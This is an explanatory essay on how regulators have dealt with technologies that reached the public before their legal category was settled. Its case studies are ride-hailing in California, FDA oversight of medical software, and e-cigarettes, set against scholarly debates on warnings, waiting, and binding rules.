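# How regulators have handled technologies deployed before their legal category was defined

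## What happens when a product arrives before the law has a category for it?

Much regulation depends on legal categories, which are classes such as "aircraft", "security" or "taxi" that each come with a set of duties and a particular regulator. Classification is the decision that a product belongs to a given legal category. This is usually easy, since a new model of car is plainly a car. But sometimes a firm releases a product to the public before any court, legislature or regulator has settled what it is. This happened with ride-hailing apps, small drones and crypto tokens (digital assets that people hold and trade on a shared online ledger). It is now happening with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using software tools or services with limited human direction. The interim period is the time between a product's public deployment and a settled classification.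 A regulator's interim strategy is whatever it does about the product during that time, including nothing.

The same service can face very different rules depending on how the law classifies it. Suppose a passenger pays a stranger for a lift across town. If that is a taxi trip, the taxi regulator is in charge. In many cities the driver then needs a special licence or medallion, which the city issues in very limited numbers, and must often charge by a fixed formula. If it is a private arrangement between two people who met through an app, those rules don't apply and the app's owner is a software business. Liability can change too. A taxi company may have to answer for a crash on its own service, while a go-between will argue that the driver alone is at fault.

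A product may also fall into different legal categories under different rules, depending partly on each rule's purpose. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, a general account of how law deals with new technology, suggest that a self-driving truck could reasonably count as a "vehicle" under speed-limit law and as a "servant" when a court decides whether the company behind it must pay for an accident.

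### Three kinds of misfit

Some new products fit no existing legal category. US federal gun laws grew up around the sale and transfer of firearms, because making a working gun at home used to take more money and skill than buying one. A 3D printer removes that obstacle, and a person who prints a gun for personal use neither sells nor transfers it. Narrow definitions can also leave a new product outside a law soon after it passes. The Audio Home Recording Act, a US law on copying music, excluded recordings on a computer's hard drive, so it didn't cover MP3 players. The Act had lost its practical force less than six years after Congress passed it.

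Sometimes a product fits several legal categories at once. Different US federal and state regulators have treated cryptocurrency as a currency, a security or a commodity, and each category brings its own obligations.

Sometimes a new product fits the wording of an existing category, but the duties that come with it make little sense. US rules require commercial trucks to stop for at least ten hours a day so that the driver can rest. Read literally, the rules would require a driverless truck to stop too.

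People talk past each other when they don't know which problem they are discussing. Crootof and Ard give the example of one person who asks whether Uber's drivers are "employees" and another who asks whether classifying them as employees leads to fair and efficient results. A court can answer the first question from existing law, but the second is about what the law should be, so careful attention to the wording won't settle it.

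The distinction between a product that fits no legal category and one that fits too many is also less firm than it looks. Crootof and Ard borrow a classroom example from the law teacher Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who asks students to imagine one body of law for houses, another for boats, and then the first houseboat. People who describe the houseboat as an overlap will choose between the existing laws or combine them, while people who describe it as a gap will call for a new law. The description is therefore part of the argument over which rules should apply, and a firm that would do badly under the old rules has a strong incentive to present its product as unprecedented.

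### Why classification comes late

The best-known explanation for late regulation is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, regulators can easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is too deeply embedded to change. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", a line quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018).

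Regulating a technology early is difficult because regulators know too little about it, including whether it will arrive at all. In the late 1960s and 1970s, some international lawyers proposed new legal regimes for weather modification, which never materialised. Regulating late is difficult mostly because of how people respond to the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how people and institutions adjust their behaviour around it, and how groups with an interest in its continuing then obstruct control. Money already spent is another obstacle. Manufacturers sold internet-connected appliances, voting machines and satellites without cybersecurity rules, and many of these are now open to hacking, but their owners are unwilling to pay for an overhaul.

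The "pacing problem" is the simpler idea that technology changes faster than law, so the gap between them grows. The 2018 essay treats the Collingridge dilemma as more or less a restatement of it. That seems wrong, or at least unhelpful. A legislature that could pass a statute in an afternoon would have no pacing problem, but it would still have to write the statute without knowing what the product was going to do. Faster procedure would not solve that; lawmakers would need something else, such as better information and rules that are easy to undo.

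Scholars also dispute how common the pacing problem is. Crootof and Ard regard real regulatory lag as the exception, arguing that most existing law applies to most new technologies most of the time. The inventor of a new gadget, for example, must still obey commercial law when selling it, and tort law (the law of compensation for injury) applies if he injures somebody with it. They are surely right about general law, but while a firm's classification is undecided, it escapes the licences, safety approvals and disclosure duties that apply only to members of a category.

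### When delay is the plan

For some products, regulators' lateness is closer to a company's business strategy, though both explanations treat it as something that simply happens to regulators. Pollman and Barry (2017) named this strategy in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*. A regulatory entrepreneur is a company that starts a business intending to get the law changed, and builds much of its plan around doing so. Ordinary corporate lobbying mostly protects a business that is already legal and profitable, whereas a regulatory entrepreneur may knowingly open a business of doubtful legality.

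Barry and Pollman's 2016 draft of the article describes how this works. The company starts serving customers without asking permission and justifies itself by pointing to a grey area in the law. If there is no grey area, the company can often create one by arguing that officials wrote the rule before its business existed and so cannot have had it in mind. It then tries to grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond. If they do respond, it mobilizes its users to put political pressure on them. When Mayor Bill de Blasio of New York proposed a cap on Uber in 2015, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed passengers a 25-minute wait and then led them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan, at least temporarily.

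According to the draft, a credible promise not to enforce a law is as good for a company as an amendment to it. A regulator that takes no action while it deliberates may therefore have given the firm most of what it wanted. A firm that sets out to grow too big to ban is deliberately bringing about the later half of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is so widely used that it is hard to control.

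Nelson (2025) goes further in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, arguing that apparent gaps between innovation and regulation are often deliberately engineered. She also argues that firms' claims that their products are unprecedented discourage governments from using existing law, the quickest tool they have. Her main evidence is ride-hailing, where firms had extensive taxi rules to avoid. This does not show that every gap is deliberate, and Nelson acknowledges that some AI systems keep changing in ways that may defeat rules built on stable definitions. Still, her argument is a good reason to ask who benefits from an unsettled classification before blaming the pace of technology.

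The strategy isn't always bad for the public. Many US states protect car dealers by forbidding carmakers to sell directly to customers. These laws had stood for over fifty years despite big manufacturers' efforts to weaken them, but Tesla, which had planned on direct sales from the start, won exceptions in several states. Laws like these survive because a few firms gain a lot from each one, while each customer loses too little to fight them. A regulatory entrepreneur organises those customers. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) describes such conduct as an overlooked source of democratic feedback. Barry and Pollman are less enthusiastic. They note that these companies seek profit and will push for the result that suits them, whether or not it suits anyone else. The companies also sometimes lose. In Ohio, a group spent over $20 million on a ballot measure to legalise marijuana on terms that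 reserved commercial growing for its own backers, and the measure failed.

### Stretching an old category or writing a new one

Eventually, someone has to either apply an existing legal category or create a new one. Lawyers debated this choice in the early days of the internet. Judge Frank Easterbrook insisted that existing law was enough, while law professor Lawrence Lessig thought cyberspace could transform the law, as a Jotwell review of Crootof and Ard's article recounts. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) raises much the same question about AI, using commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet as precedents.

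Courts and regulators overwhelmingly stretch old law to cover new products by analogy. This takes less effort than writing new law, and it lets people who disagree about principles agree on an outcome. The hard part is deciding which similarities matter. In 1916, a federal court in Montana considered whether a statute on the forfeiture of wagons that carried liquor into prohibited areas also covered a car. The statute could cover the car if its purpose was to stop the liquor, but not if its purpose was to regulate the means of conveyance. The court held that the car was not covered, although nothing about cars themselves required that answer.

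Crootof and Ard use submarines to show how a bad analogy can lead to an impractical rule. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 put submarines under the rules for surface warships, which required a submarine to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it. But a submarine has no room for them and cannot safely escort a captured ship to port. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, though it still technically binds the states that signed.

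Legislators can tailor a new law to a product, but only to the product as it exists when they draft the law. New York, for example, still has a statute that requires passenger lifts to have a seat for the operator. New categories also attract lobbying, because the public may not notice a narrow statute while the few firms it covers follow it closely. Crootof and Ard cite California's 2013 category for ride-hailing companies, which came after intensive lobbying and imposed fewer obligations than taxi law. I think this is a reason to look at who drafted a new category, but not a case against new categories in general.

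### What a regulator can do in the meantime

Neither course is quick, and regulators have found a number of things to do in the interim period.

- Waiting means taking no specific action on the product and leaving it to general law, such as the law of fraud or negligence, while evidence builds up.
- Guidance is a regulator's published view of the law, and a warning is guidance that draws attention to a risk. Guidance does not itself bind firms. A binding rule does: the regulator makes it under statutory procedure and can enforce it directly.
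- Case-by-case enforcement settles what the law covers through actions against individual firms. Other firms have to work out their own position from the results.
- An exemption or waiver lets a named operator depart from a rule, usually on conditions.
- A new legal category gives the product a class of its own, with duties written for it.
- A functional definition picks out products by what they do, whatever their makers call them and however they are built.
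- An activity-based rule attaches a duty to carrying out an activity, whoever does it and with whatever technology. A town that forbids noise above 50 decibels at night never has to decide whether a new machine is a leaf blower.
- A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which selected firms test a product on real users under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed.

Regulators combine responses such as warnings and enforcement actions, and the order can matter as much as the choice. A warning issued before an enforcement action gives firms a chance to change course, while one issued afterwards mostly explains an action already taken against another firm.

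### Five tests

Comparing what regulators did about taxis with what they did about tokens requires some common measures. Five are used from here on.

Harm prevented is the most important measure of a regulatory strategy and the hardest to observe. Estimates of it will often be rough, because accident counts and fraud losses only include what went wrong under the strategy, not what would have gone wrong without it.

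Speed is the time from public deployment until firms know their duties and a regulator can enforce them. A statement issued within weeks gets less credit for speed if firms can safely ignore it.

Survival in court means that the measure stands when a firm challenges it. This often conflicts with speed, because the regulator relies on the same procedures that slow down rule-writing to defend the rule. If a court strikes the rule down, the interim period starts again after years have already passed.

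Entrants face licence fees, legal bills and delays, which a large company can absorb more easily than a small one. Incumbents bear costs when a rival does the same work without the same duties, as when a taxi owner who bought a medallion competes with a driver who didn't need one. A regulatory strategy can look cheaper than it is if only one group's costs are counted.

The idea of favouring ease of later correction comes from Collingridge, who answered his dilemma by preferring decisions that people can reverse once they know more. One way to do this is with sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. But some mistakes are easier to get corrected than others. The makers of a safe product that was wrongly restricted have the money and motive to get the restriction lifted, while the people harmed by a product that was wrongly allowed are often scattered, and each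 has too little at stake to organise. For example, the health risks of lead in petrol were known in the 1920s, but the industry held off regulation for more than fifty years.

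## Should a regulator wait, warn or make binding rules?

To make a binding rule, a US agency normally has to publish a draft, invite and answer comments, and then defend the rule in court. That often takes years, and a new product can gain millions of users in the meantime. So the agency may prefer to wait until it knows more, or to tell firms informally what it expects and hint at what will happen if they don't comply.

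Some scholars favor waiting. *Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010) recommends that regulators restrain themselves while a technology is still taking shape. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the urge to legislate for new technology is, more often than not, stronger than the justification for it, and favors letting courts develop the law case by case. One advantage of courts is that they don't have to gather the information themselves, because the litigants supply it. For this reason Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov, in *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?*, prefer judges to legislators where a technology's risk is obvious and only needs weighing against its benefits. They treat technologies that may do unforeseeable harm separately, because nobody can yet calculate the harms and benefits. An unclassified product can easily fall into this second group, and a court will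 do nothing about it until somebody sues.

### Wu and Brito on threats

*Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) argues that warnings are sometimes the better tool, though most legal scholars regard an agency that governs by them as lazy or as dodging judicial review. *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014) replies that Wu's idea is wrong and dangerous.

Wu uses "threats" to mean nonbinding signals that an agency may act against something a firm is doing or planning. The agency sends these signals through warning letters, speeches, legal interpretations or private meetings.

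Wu argues that the choice should depend on how settled the industry is. In a mature industry, the agency knows the relevant facts and should use formal procedures. In a young one, a rule would rest on guesses, would probably last a long time and might spend years in litigation. But if the agency does nothing, the industry's norms and business models form without any public say. A warning gives the agency some early influence, and the agency can withdraw it if it proves mistaken.

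One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Powell told broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use any application. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet phone calls. The company settled in less than a month and paid $15,000, without admitting that it had done wrong or that the FCC had authority over the matter.

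Brito compares regulating by warning to a protection racket. He says an agency doesn't have to choose between guessing and doing nothing, because it can hold workshops, open an inquiry, or start writing a rule and drop it later. He also points out that an agency that knows too little to write a good rule knows too little to issue a good warning. A mistaken warning may do less harm than a mistaken rule, but an agency may make more mistakes if it finds warnings easy to issue.

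The point about inquiries is weaker than it looks, because an inquiry leaves the market as it is while the agency gathers facts, and the companies that Pollman and Barry describe use that time to grow too big to ban. Brito's point about the courts is stronger. Wu holds that a firm that disagrees with a warning can ignore it and see whether the agency acts, but in practice this can be very hard. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sometimes advised government purchasers not to deal with a company that had received a warning letter from the agency. When companies sued over such letters, the FDA argued that it had not yet taken final action for a court to review.

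Brito's own case study is Buckyballs, sets of small, powerful magnets that two friends began selling as a desk toy in 2009. Some children swallowed the magnets and suffered intestinal blockages. Brito blames threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission for driving the manufacturer out of business, which happened before any judge had ruled. But the danger was real, and the Commission's later formal rule didn't survive. The rule effectively banned such magnets in 2014, a federal appeals court struck it down in 2016, and calls to poison centres about swallowed magnets then rose sharply.

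There is good evidence that threats change what firms do. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) collects studies of this effect in industries from electricity to Swedish textiles, where firms promised to use less of certain chemicals. They found that companies are more willing to make voluntary commitments where regulators have a record of enforcing the law, so an agency that only warns will probably lose its influence. These studies mostly show that firms complied, not that the agency asked for the right thing. Outsiders often can't check what it asked for, because much of the pressure takes place in private. Álvarez Ugarte would let regulators keep using threats but make routine communications between officials and companies more transparent.

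### Cortez on warnings that never end

Brito thinks warnings have too much force, while Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, worries that they end up with too little. An agency adopts an informal position as a stopgap, nobody has to do anything to keep it in place, and it hardens into a weak default. By then it usually takes a tragedy or some other massive failure to revive interest in regulating.

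Cortez advises agencies to use warnings only as a short first step towards binding law. Agencies that fear acting too early can experiment with timing rules or other kinds of enforcement instead of avoiding firm action altogether. A writer at Technology Liberation Front, a blog sceptical of technology regulation, says Cortez's call for "decisive, well-timed regulation" is the precautionary principle (roughly, restricting new technologies until somebody shows that they are safe) under another name. That seems unfair, because Cortez accepts informal warnings as a first step.

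Cortez holds up the FCC as a model. It turned Powell's speech into a policy statement in 2005, tried to enforce the statement against the cable company Comcast in 2008, and adopted binding rules in 2010. Powell had not wanted such rules, and in 2004, as Reason magazine recounts, he called the case for them "unconvincing and speculative". The attempt to enforce the policy statement also failed in court. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the FCC's decision against Comcast because the agency lacked jurisdiction over the service.

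The FCC's binding rules have done little better since Cortez wrote. The D.C. Circuit struck down their main parts in January 2014. The FCC reclassified broadband in 2015 and won in court, then repealed its own rules in 2017 and brought them back in 2024. In January 2025, another appeals court held that it had no power to make them. So making binding rules early will not settle a classification that the statute doesn't support. But it does bring the question before a judge, and no court was going to decide whether the FCC had the authority it was using as long as companies settled the way Madison River did.

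### Forty years of medical software

Cortez gives the FDA's treatment of medical software as the opposite example. In September 1987 the agency published a draft policy on when a computer product counts as a medical device, a legal category that brings safety duties and often a review before sale. A 1989 version became known as the Draft Software Policy. By then, software faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had injured and killed patients.

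The FDA never finalised the draft. It once planned to replace it with a new risk-based scheme, according to MD+DI's *Advancing Technologies Put Device Software on the Fast Track*, but no general policy followed, and it withdrew the draft in 2005. The agency explains in *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) that medical software had multiplied and become too varied and complex for the old document. The withdrawal left the industry "somewhat in the dark", according to BNA Medical Devices Law & Industry Report's *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'*. Sherkow (2022), in *Writing Definitions in Rewriting Nature*, quotes a harsher summary from an essay he wrote with Cortez: "FDA offered only tentative guidance, and then—nothing."

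Even without a general software policy, the FDA went on classifying particular types of software and reviewing individual products. When critics called the system too lax, the agency told the Los Angeles Times (*Medical device software criticized as under-regulated*, 2011) that manufacturers had to demonstrate safety even in its accelerated process, and that pacemaker software got more scrutiny than thermometer software. In *Trustworthy Medical Device Software*, Fu counted 537 FDA recalls attributed to software and argued that preventable injuries and deaths had continued long after the Therac-25. The recalls show that a lot of faulty software reached patients, but not how much of it a general policy would have stopped, since many of these products had already been through some kind of FDA oversight.

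One idea in the old draft outlived it. The FDA had proposed to leave most software alone if a competent professional could check its output before it affected a patient. In December 2016 Congress put something very similar into the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some software out of the device category. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's current guidance, sets out the Act's conditions for decision-support software, meaning programs that help doctors and other professionals decide on diagnosis or treatment. To escape the device category, the software must meet all of them:

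- It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or readings from devices such as heart monitors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decision or gives that person recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

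Cortez expected that only a shock would break the inertia, but Congress acted without one. The Act also did the opposite of what he had hoped by putting part of the FDA's weak default into statute.

The Act left the FDA to interpret its conditions, and the agency took nearly six years and two drafts to do so (McCarty, 2022, *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*). The final guidance of September 2022 drew immediate criticism for treating software as a device if it supported urgent decisions. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, complained that the FDA had added conditions that were arguably not in the statute. Healthcare Dive reported that Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, also asked the agency to return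 to an older, looser reading of the Act.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed the guidance, and it issued another version on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the 2022 text with the 6 January version. The 2022 text treated software that gave a doctor one answer, instead of a list of options, as a device. The new text keeps that view, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore go on sale without review, but one that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours can't. The guidance gives no rule for programs that fall between those two, and the FDA can withdraw its leniency at any time.

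The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. It went further with some individualised therapies, announcing a new approach in a medical journal months before it published draft guidance, according to *FDA's Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* (Oyster, Weinman and Bushman, 2026). But informality also makes correction quick, as Wu predicted. On the same day in January, the FDA also abandoned the reasoning of a warning letter to WHOOP, the maker of a wearable that estimates blood pressure. Brito had doubted that regulators would retract their threats so readily.

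Firms have not benefited equally from that flexibility, and an informal policy can do the most harm to those that ask about it. In Gonzalez and Newberger's experience as lawyers, when small, cautious companies asked the FDA about wearables much like those of the big technology firms, the agency told them their products were medical devices. Meanwhile, the big firms sold watches with unregulated heart-rate monitors.

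Formal rulemaking does not guarantee an answer either. The FDA proposed a rule on generic drug labels in 2013, but years later the unfinished rule dropped off its list of forthcoming rules, according to RAPS's *Enforcement delays a tricky balance for FDA*. For medical devices that use generative AI, the agency is again gathering views. Its August 2026 discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency plans to draft advice on the subject over the coming year, according to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

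### E-cigarettes

E-cigarettes, which reached the US market around 2007, are battery-powered devices that heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales. The FDA's first response was to classify them as unapproved drug-delivery devices and begin stopping shipments at the border. If this classification had held, makers would have had to prove in clinical trials that their products were safe and effective, and most would probably have left the market.

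Two e-cigarette importers went to court in 2009. That June, while the case was under way, Congress passed the Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA power over tobacco products for the first time and defined them to include products derived from tobacco, as nicotine normally is. In *Sottera v. FDA*, decided in December 2010, the D.C. Circuit held that the FDA could treat e-cigarettes as drug products only if the seller made therapeutic claims, such as helping people quit smoking. Otherwise they were tobacco products.

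This settled the legal category of e-cigarettes but brought almost no requirements with it. The Act applied automatically only to cigarettes, loose tobacco for cigarettes and smokeless tobacco. For anything else, the FDA first had to issue a rule "deeming" the product to be covered. It announced in April 2011 that it would do so, proposed the rule in April 2014 and finished it in May 2016. Until the rule took effect that August, no federal law set a minimum age for buying an e-cigarette, and the FDA reviewed none of the ordinary products on sale.

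From 8 August 2016, a new e-cigarette needed FDA authorisation before anyone could sell it. Products already on the market could stay until August 2018, and for up to a year longer if their makers had applied by then and the FDA was still considering the application. To authorise a product, the FDA had to find that it was appropriate for the protection of public health, which meant weighing the chance that smokers would switch to it against the chance that non-smokers would start using it.

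In August 2017, under Gottlieb, the FDA issued guidance without inviting comment that postponed the deadline for e-cigarette applications to 2022 and let products stay on sale for as long as the review took. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued. In May 2019 a federal judge in Maryland threw out the postponement, holding that the FDA had exceeded its powers and skipped the required procedure. He ordered companies to apply within ten months, but the pandemic delayed the deadline to 9 September 2020. Companies then applied for more than six million products, most of them flavoured liquids. The FDA authorised its first e-cigarette in October 2021, about 14 years after e-cigarettes first went on sale.

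The figures for teenage vaping in the meantime come from the National Youth Tobacco Survey, a federal questionnaire given to school pupils. They cover high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days.

| Year | Share of high-school students | Events that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | FDA announces that it will write a rule |
| 2012 | 2.8% | |
| 2013 | 4.5% | |
| 2014 | 13.4% | FDA proposes the rule |
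| 2015 | 16.0% | Juul goes on sale |
| 2016 | 11.3% | Rule takes effect |
| 2017 | 11.7% | FDA postpones the review deadline |
| 2018 | 20.8% | |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Court rejects the postponement |
| 2020 | 19.6% | Applications fall due |
| 2021 | 11.3% | FDA authorises the first product |
| 2022 | 14.1% | |
| 2023 | 10.0% | |
| 2024 | 7.8% | |

The 2021 figure is hard to compare with the others, because many pupils answered from home during the pandemic.

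The timing makes it hard to blame the 2017 postponement for the peak two years later. Much of the rise involved Juul, a small, high-nicotine device that came out in June 2015. Under the original timetable, its maker had until August 2018 to apply and could have kept selling it for another year during the review. Pupils answered the 2018 and 2019 surveys in the first half of each year, so Juul could have been lawfully on sale during both even if the FDA had not postponed the deadline. The postponement may still have done some harm, because a company that expects a review next year has more reason to be careful about how it markets to teenagers than one whose review is five years away.

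The delay before 2016 seems to have done more harm. If the deeming rule had taken effect before June 2015, Juul would have needed authorisation before its first sale. Teenage use also roughly tripled between 2013 and 2014, while the rule was still a proposal. A faster rule might not have prevented the surge, because the FDA would have had to enforce it, and since 2020 it has struggled to keep unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes out of shops.

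The falls are also hard to credit to the FDA's reviews. Use dropped in 2016, before the agency had reviewed anything. The 2020 survey ended in March, months before the court-ordered deadline. By March, Juul's maker had withdrawn most of its flavours, Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco products to 21, an outbreak of lung injuries had frightened many users, and the FDA had begun to act against flavoured cartridges.

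The table also does not measure the whole effect on health. In the same survey, cigarette smoking among high-school students fell from 15.8% in 2011 to 5.8% in 2019. Researchers disagree about how much e-cigarettes contributed to this decline and how many adults they helped to quit. If e-cigarettes replaced a lot of smoking, having them on the market did good as well as harm in some of the years without review.

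The years of informal guidance led to one more dispute. In 2021 the FDA rejected applications from two small makers of flavoured liquids because they lacked strong evidence that the flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did. The companies objected that earlier guidance had led them to think long-term studies might not be necessary, and that the FDA had called marketing plans critical but then hadn't looked at theirs. A federal appeals court sided with them. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. It found the rejections sufficiently consistent with the guidance, and told the appeals court to reconsider whether ignoring the marketing plans had made any difference.

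The decision lets agencies learn as applications come in, which fits Wu's argument. It also means that firms rely on loosely worded guidance at their own risk, whether they sell flavoured liquids or the crypto tokens that staff at the US securities regulator have published views on. Such guidance should count for little in judging how quickly regulators tell firms their duties.

### Rules with a date on them

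Sunset clauses are the obvious way to act on Cortez's advice about timing. An agency can attach one to its guidance or to a binding rule it had to write with little information. The FDA's software draft shows that a sunset clause isn't enough by itself. The agency ended that policy in 2005 with no replacement ready, which left firms with even less guidance than before. A better arrangement would require the agency to propose a binding rule some time before the guidance lapses, or to explain publicly why the product doesn't need one.

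Sunset clauses have drawbacks too. Each one gives an industry a scheduled occasion to lobby, and a busy agency may renew a bad rule out of habit or let a good one lapse. Firms may also put off an expensive change if they think the rule requiring it will expire in two years.

A regulator's deadline needs some consequence if it is missed. When the FDA moved its e-cigarette deadline, the products stayed on sale, so their makers lost nothing from the delay. Congress has sometimes set deadlines that restrict industry if the regulator misses them. In 1984 it ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes in stages, and barred firms from disposing of a waste on land if the agency had set no standard for it by the final date. This gave industry a reason to want the standards on time. The agency issued the last of them in May 1990, just as the ban was due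 to start.

An automatic ban is much harsher once millions of people use a product, and a ban on e-cigarettes might have sent some users back to cigarettes. A freeze on new products is milder because it lets existing products stay on sale and makes new ones wait for permission, though it also protects the firms that entered the market first. If the FDA had been able to impose a freeze in 2011, smokers could have kept the e-cigarettes they were using, and Juul would have had to apply before launching. But the agency could not do that until it finished the deeming rule, so Congress would have had to write the freeze into the 2009 Act.

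## How did ride-hailing get a new legal category, and what did it leave unsettled?

Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2010. Customers used its app to summon a limousine, and the fare depended on time and distance, much as in a taxi. That October the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates limousines and other charter vehicles, told Uber to stop operating without CPUC permission, but the company continued. In 2012 two more companies, Lyft and Sidecar, began matching passengers with people who drove their own cars and had no commercial licence. The CPUC sent them cease-and-desist letters in August and fined all three companies $20,000 each in November, but they kept operating.

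The companies said they ran a platform where drivers and passengers found each other, and denied that they provided transport. Lyft and Sidecar added that passengers only made a voluntary "donation". According to the draft of the CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking*, the commission's staff disagreed. In their view, the companies set or suggested the fare, collected it, and were the ones a passenger would turn to if something went wrong. The commission itself had not decided how its rules should apply to such businesses, so it opened a rulemaking in December 2012.

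### Settlements in the meantime

At the end of January 2013, the commission reached agreements with Uber and with Zimride, the company behind Lyft. Sidecar later got one too. The commission suspended its letters and citations and let the companies operate until the rulemaking ended. In return, Uber had to show proof of insurance and check drivers' driving and criminal records (CPUC, 2013). Lyft also agreed to carry $1 million of liability insurance, though HuffPost reported that Lyft said it was already doing many of the things the settlement required.

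These agreements gave the commission some enforceable safety conditions nearly eight months before it had rules. The FDA had nothing comparable for e-cigarettes before 2016. But the agreements also let the disputed business grow. Uber had so far worked with licensed drivers, but it told customers that its agreement made rides from unlicensed drivers legal and that it would soon offer them. A narrower agreement could have covered only the services each company already ran, requiring Uber to wait for the rules before launching a new one.

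At a workshop that April, the taxi companies' trade association complained that the settlements had approved a new kind of regulation in advance. The commission replied that the settlements were a first step towards regulating the ride-hailing companies. That reply was fair, but by September a ban would have taken away a service that the commission had allowed people to use for months.

### The transportation network company

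The California Public Utilities Commission voted unanimously for new rules on 19 September 2013, according to *Phys.org*'s *California adopts car-sharing service regulations* (2013). The commission's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013), Decision 13-09-045, created a legal category called the transportation network company (TNC). A TNC is an organisation in California that provides "prearranged transportation services for compensation" and uses an app or online platform to connect passengers with drivers in their personal vehicles.

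Each part of the definition answered an argument that somebody had made during the rulemaking:

- "For compensation" covers Lyft's and Sidecar's donations. The commission relied partly on a 1965 decision about the owner of a skating rink who wanted to drive customers there. It had held then that even free rides count as paid transport if the business benefits from them.
- "Prearranged" separates TNCs from taxis, which can pick people up on the street.
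- "Personal vehicles" separates them from limousine companies. A TNC may not own the cars.

The companies had also hoped to use a legal exemption for ridesharing, but it covers trips the driver is making anyway, such as a shared commute. The commission pointed out that Lyft was recruiting drivers by promising up to $35 an hour.

The main duties fall on the company:

- **Licensing.** The company needs a permit from the commission, but its drivers don't. It pays a third of one per cent of its Californian revenue in fees.
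- **Background checks.** It must run a national criminal check on each driver before the first trip. Convictions in the past seven years for offences such as violence, theft, fraud or drink-driving rule a driver out.
- **Training.** It must set up a training programme and file it with the commission, which left the content largely to the company.
- **Insurance.** It must hold at least $1 million of liability cover per incident for times when drivers are "providing TNC services".

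The company must also inspect each car on 19 points and suspend a driver after a complaint about drink or drugs.

The commission did all this in only nine months because it did not need a new statute. California law already let it regulate charter vehicles and write special rules for a new type of carrier, as it had done in 1997 for services that drive children.

The new category was made quickly to fit a few companies, and it soon needed adjusting. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decided that UberX, Uber's service with private cars, was a transportation network company (TNC) and that its original limousine service was not, but it postponed classifying the parent company. The CPUC's *Proposed Decision on Phase II Issues* (2016) would have postponed that question again and counted a car leased for more than four months as a "personal vehicle". Driverless taxis have no driver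 with a personal vehicle, so the commission later created separate permits for them.

### Why city taxi rules did not apply

In California, cities and counties regulate taxis, and the state's Public Utilities Commission regulates charter vehicles. The state constitution bars cities from regulating matters that the legislature has given to the commission. So once the commission held that transportation network companies (TNCs) were a type of charter carrier, city taxi rules no longer applied to them.

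That conclusion depended heavily on the word "prearranged", which the statute does not define. Washington State required at least 15 minutes between booking and pick-up for similar vehicles, and an international association of taxi regulators had suggested 30. Either limit would have excluded a typical Uber trip. The CPUC set no minimum, reasoning that a passenger arranges the ride in advance by downloading the app, accepting its terms and entering a location.

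Los Angeles had sent its own cease-and-desist letters in June 2013. The companies ignored them, arguing that the city had no power to enforce taxi rules against them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State to L.A.: Hands off Uber, Lyft, Sidecar and InstantCab*. socalTECH's *California Public Utilities Commissions Approves Rules For Lyft, SideCar, Uber* (2013) reported that cities were still resisting after the state's decision.

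Taxi companies objected that using an app to call a car doesn't change what the car does. Luxor Cab, a San Francisco firm, added that taxi companies had used similar technology for years. The trade association predicted that if a strict system and a lenient one coexisted, businesses would move to the lenient one to save money until no regulated taxi industry was left.

The commission answered that its rules resembled San Francisco's taxi rules. Both did require $1 million in insurance. But the city's transport agency listed drug and alcohol testing among the usual taxi and limousine rules, while the commission's new rules for TNCs relied on passenger complaints. More importantly, the commission did not limit the number of cars or set fares. San Francisco did both for taxis, and since 2010 it had been selling taxi medallions for $250,000 each. Buyers had paid for protection from competition,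 which the new category made much less valuable. The city's largest taxi company, Yellow Cab, filed for bankruptcy in 2016, blaming accident claims as well as the new competition.

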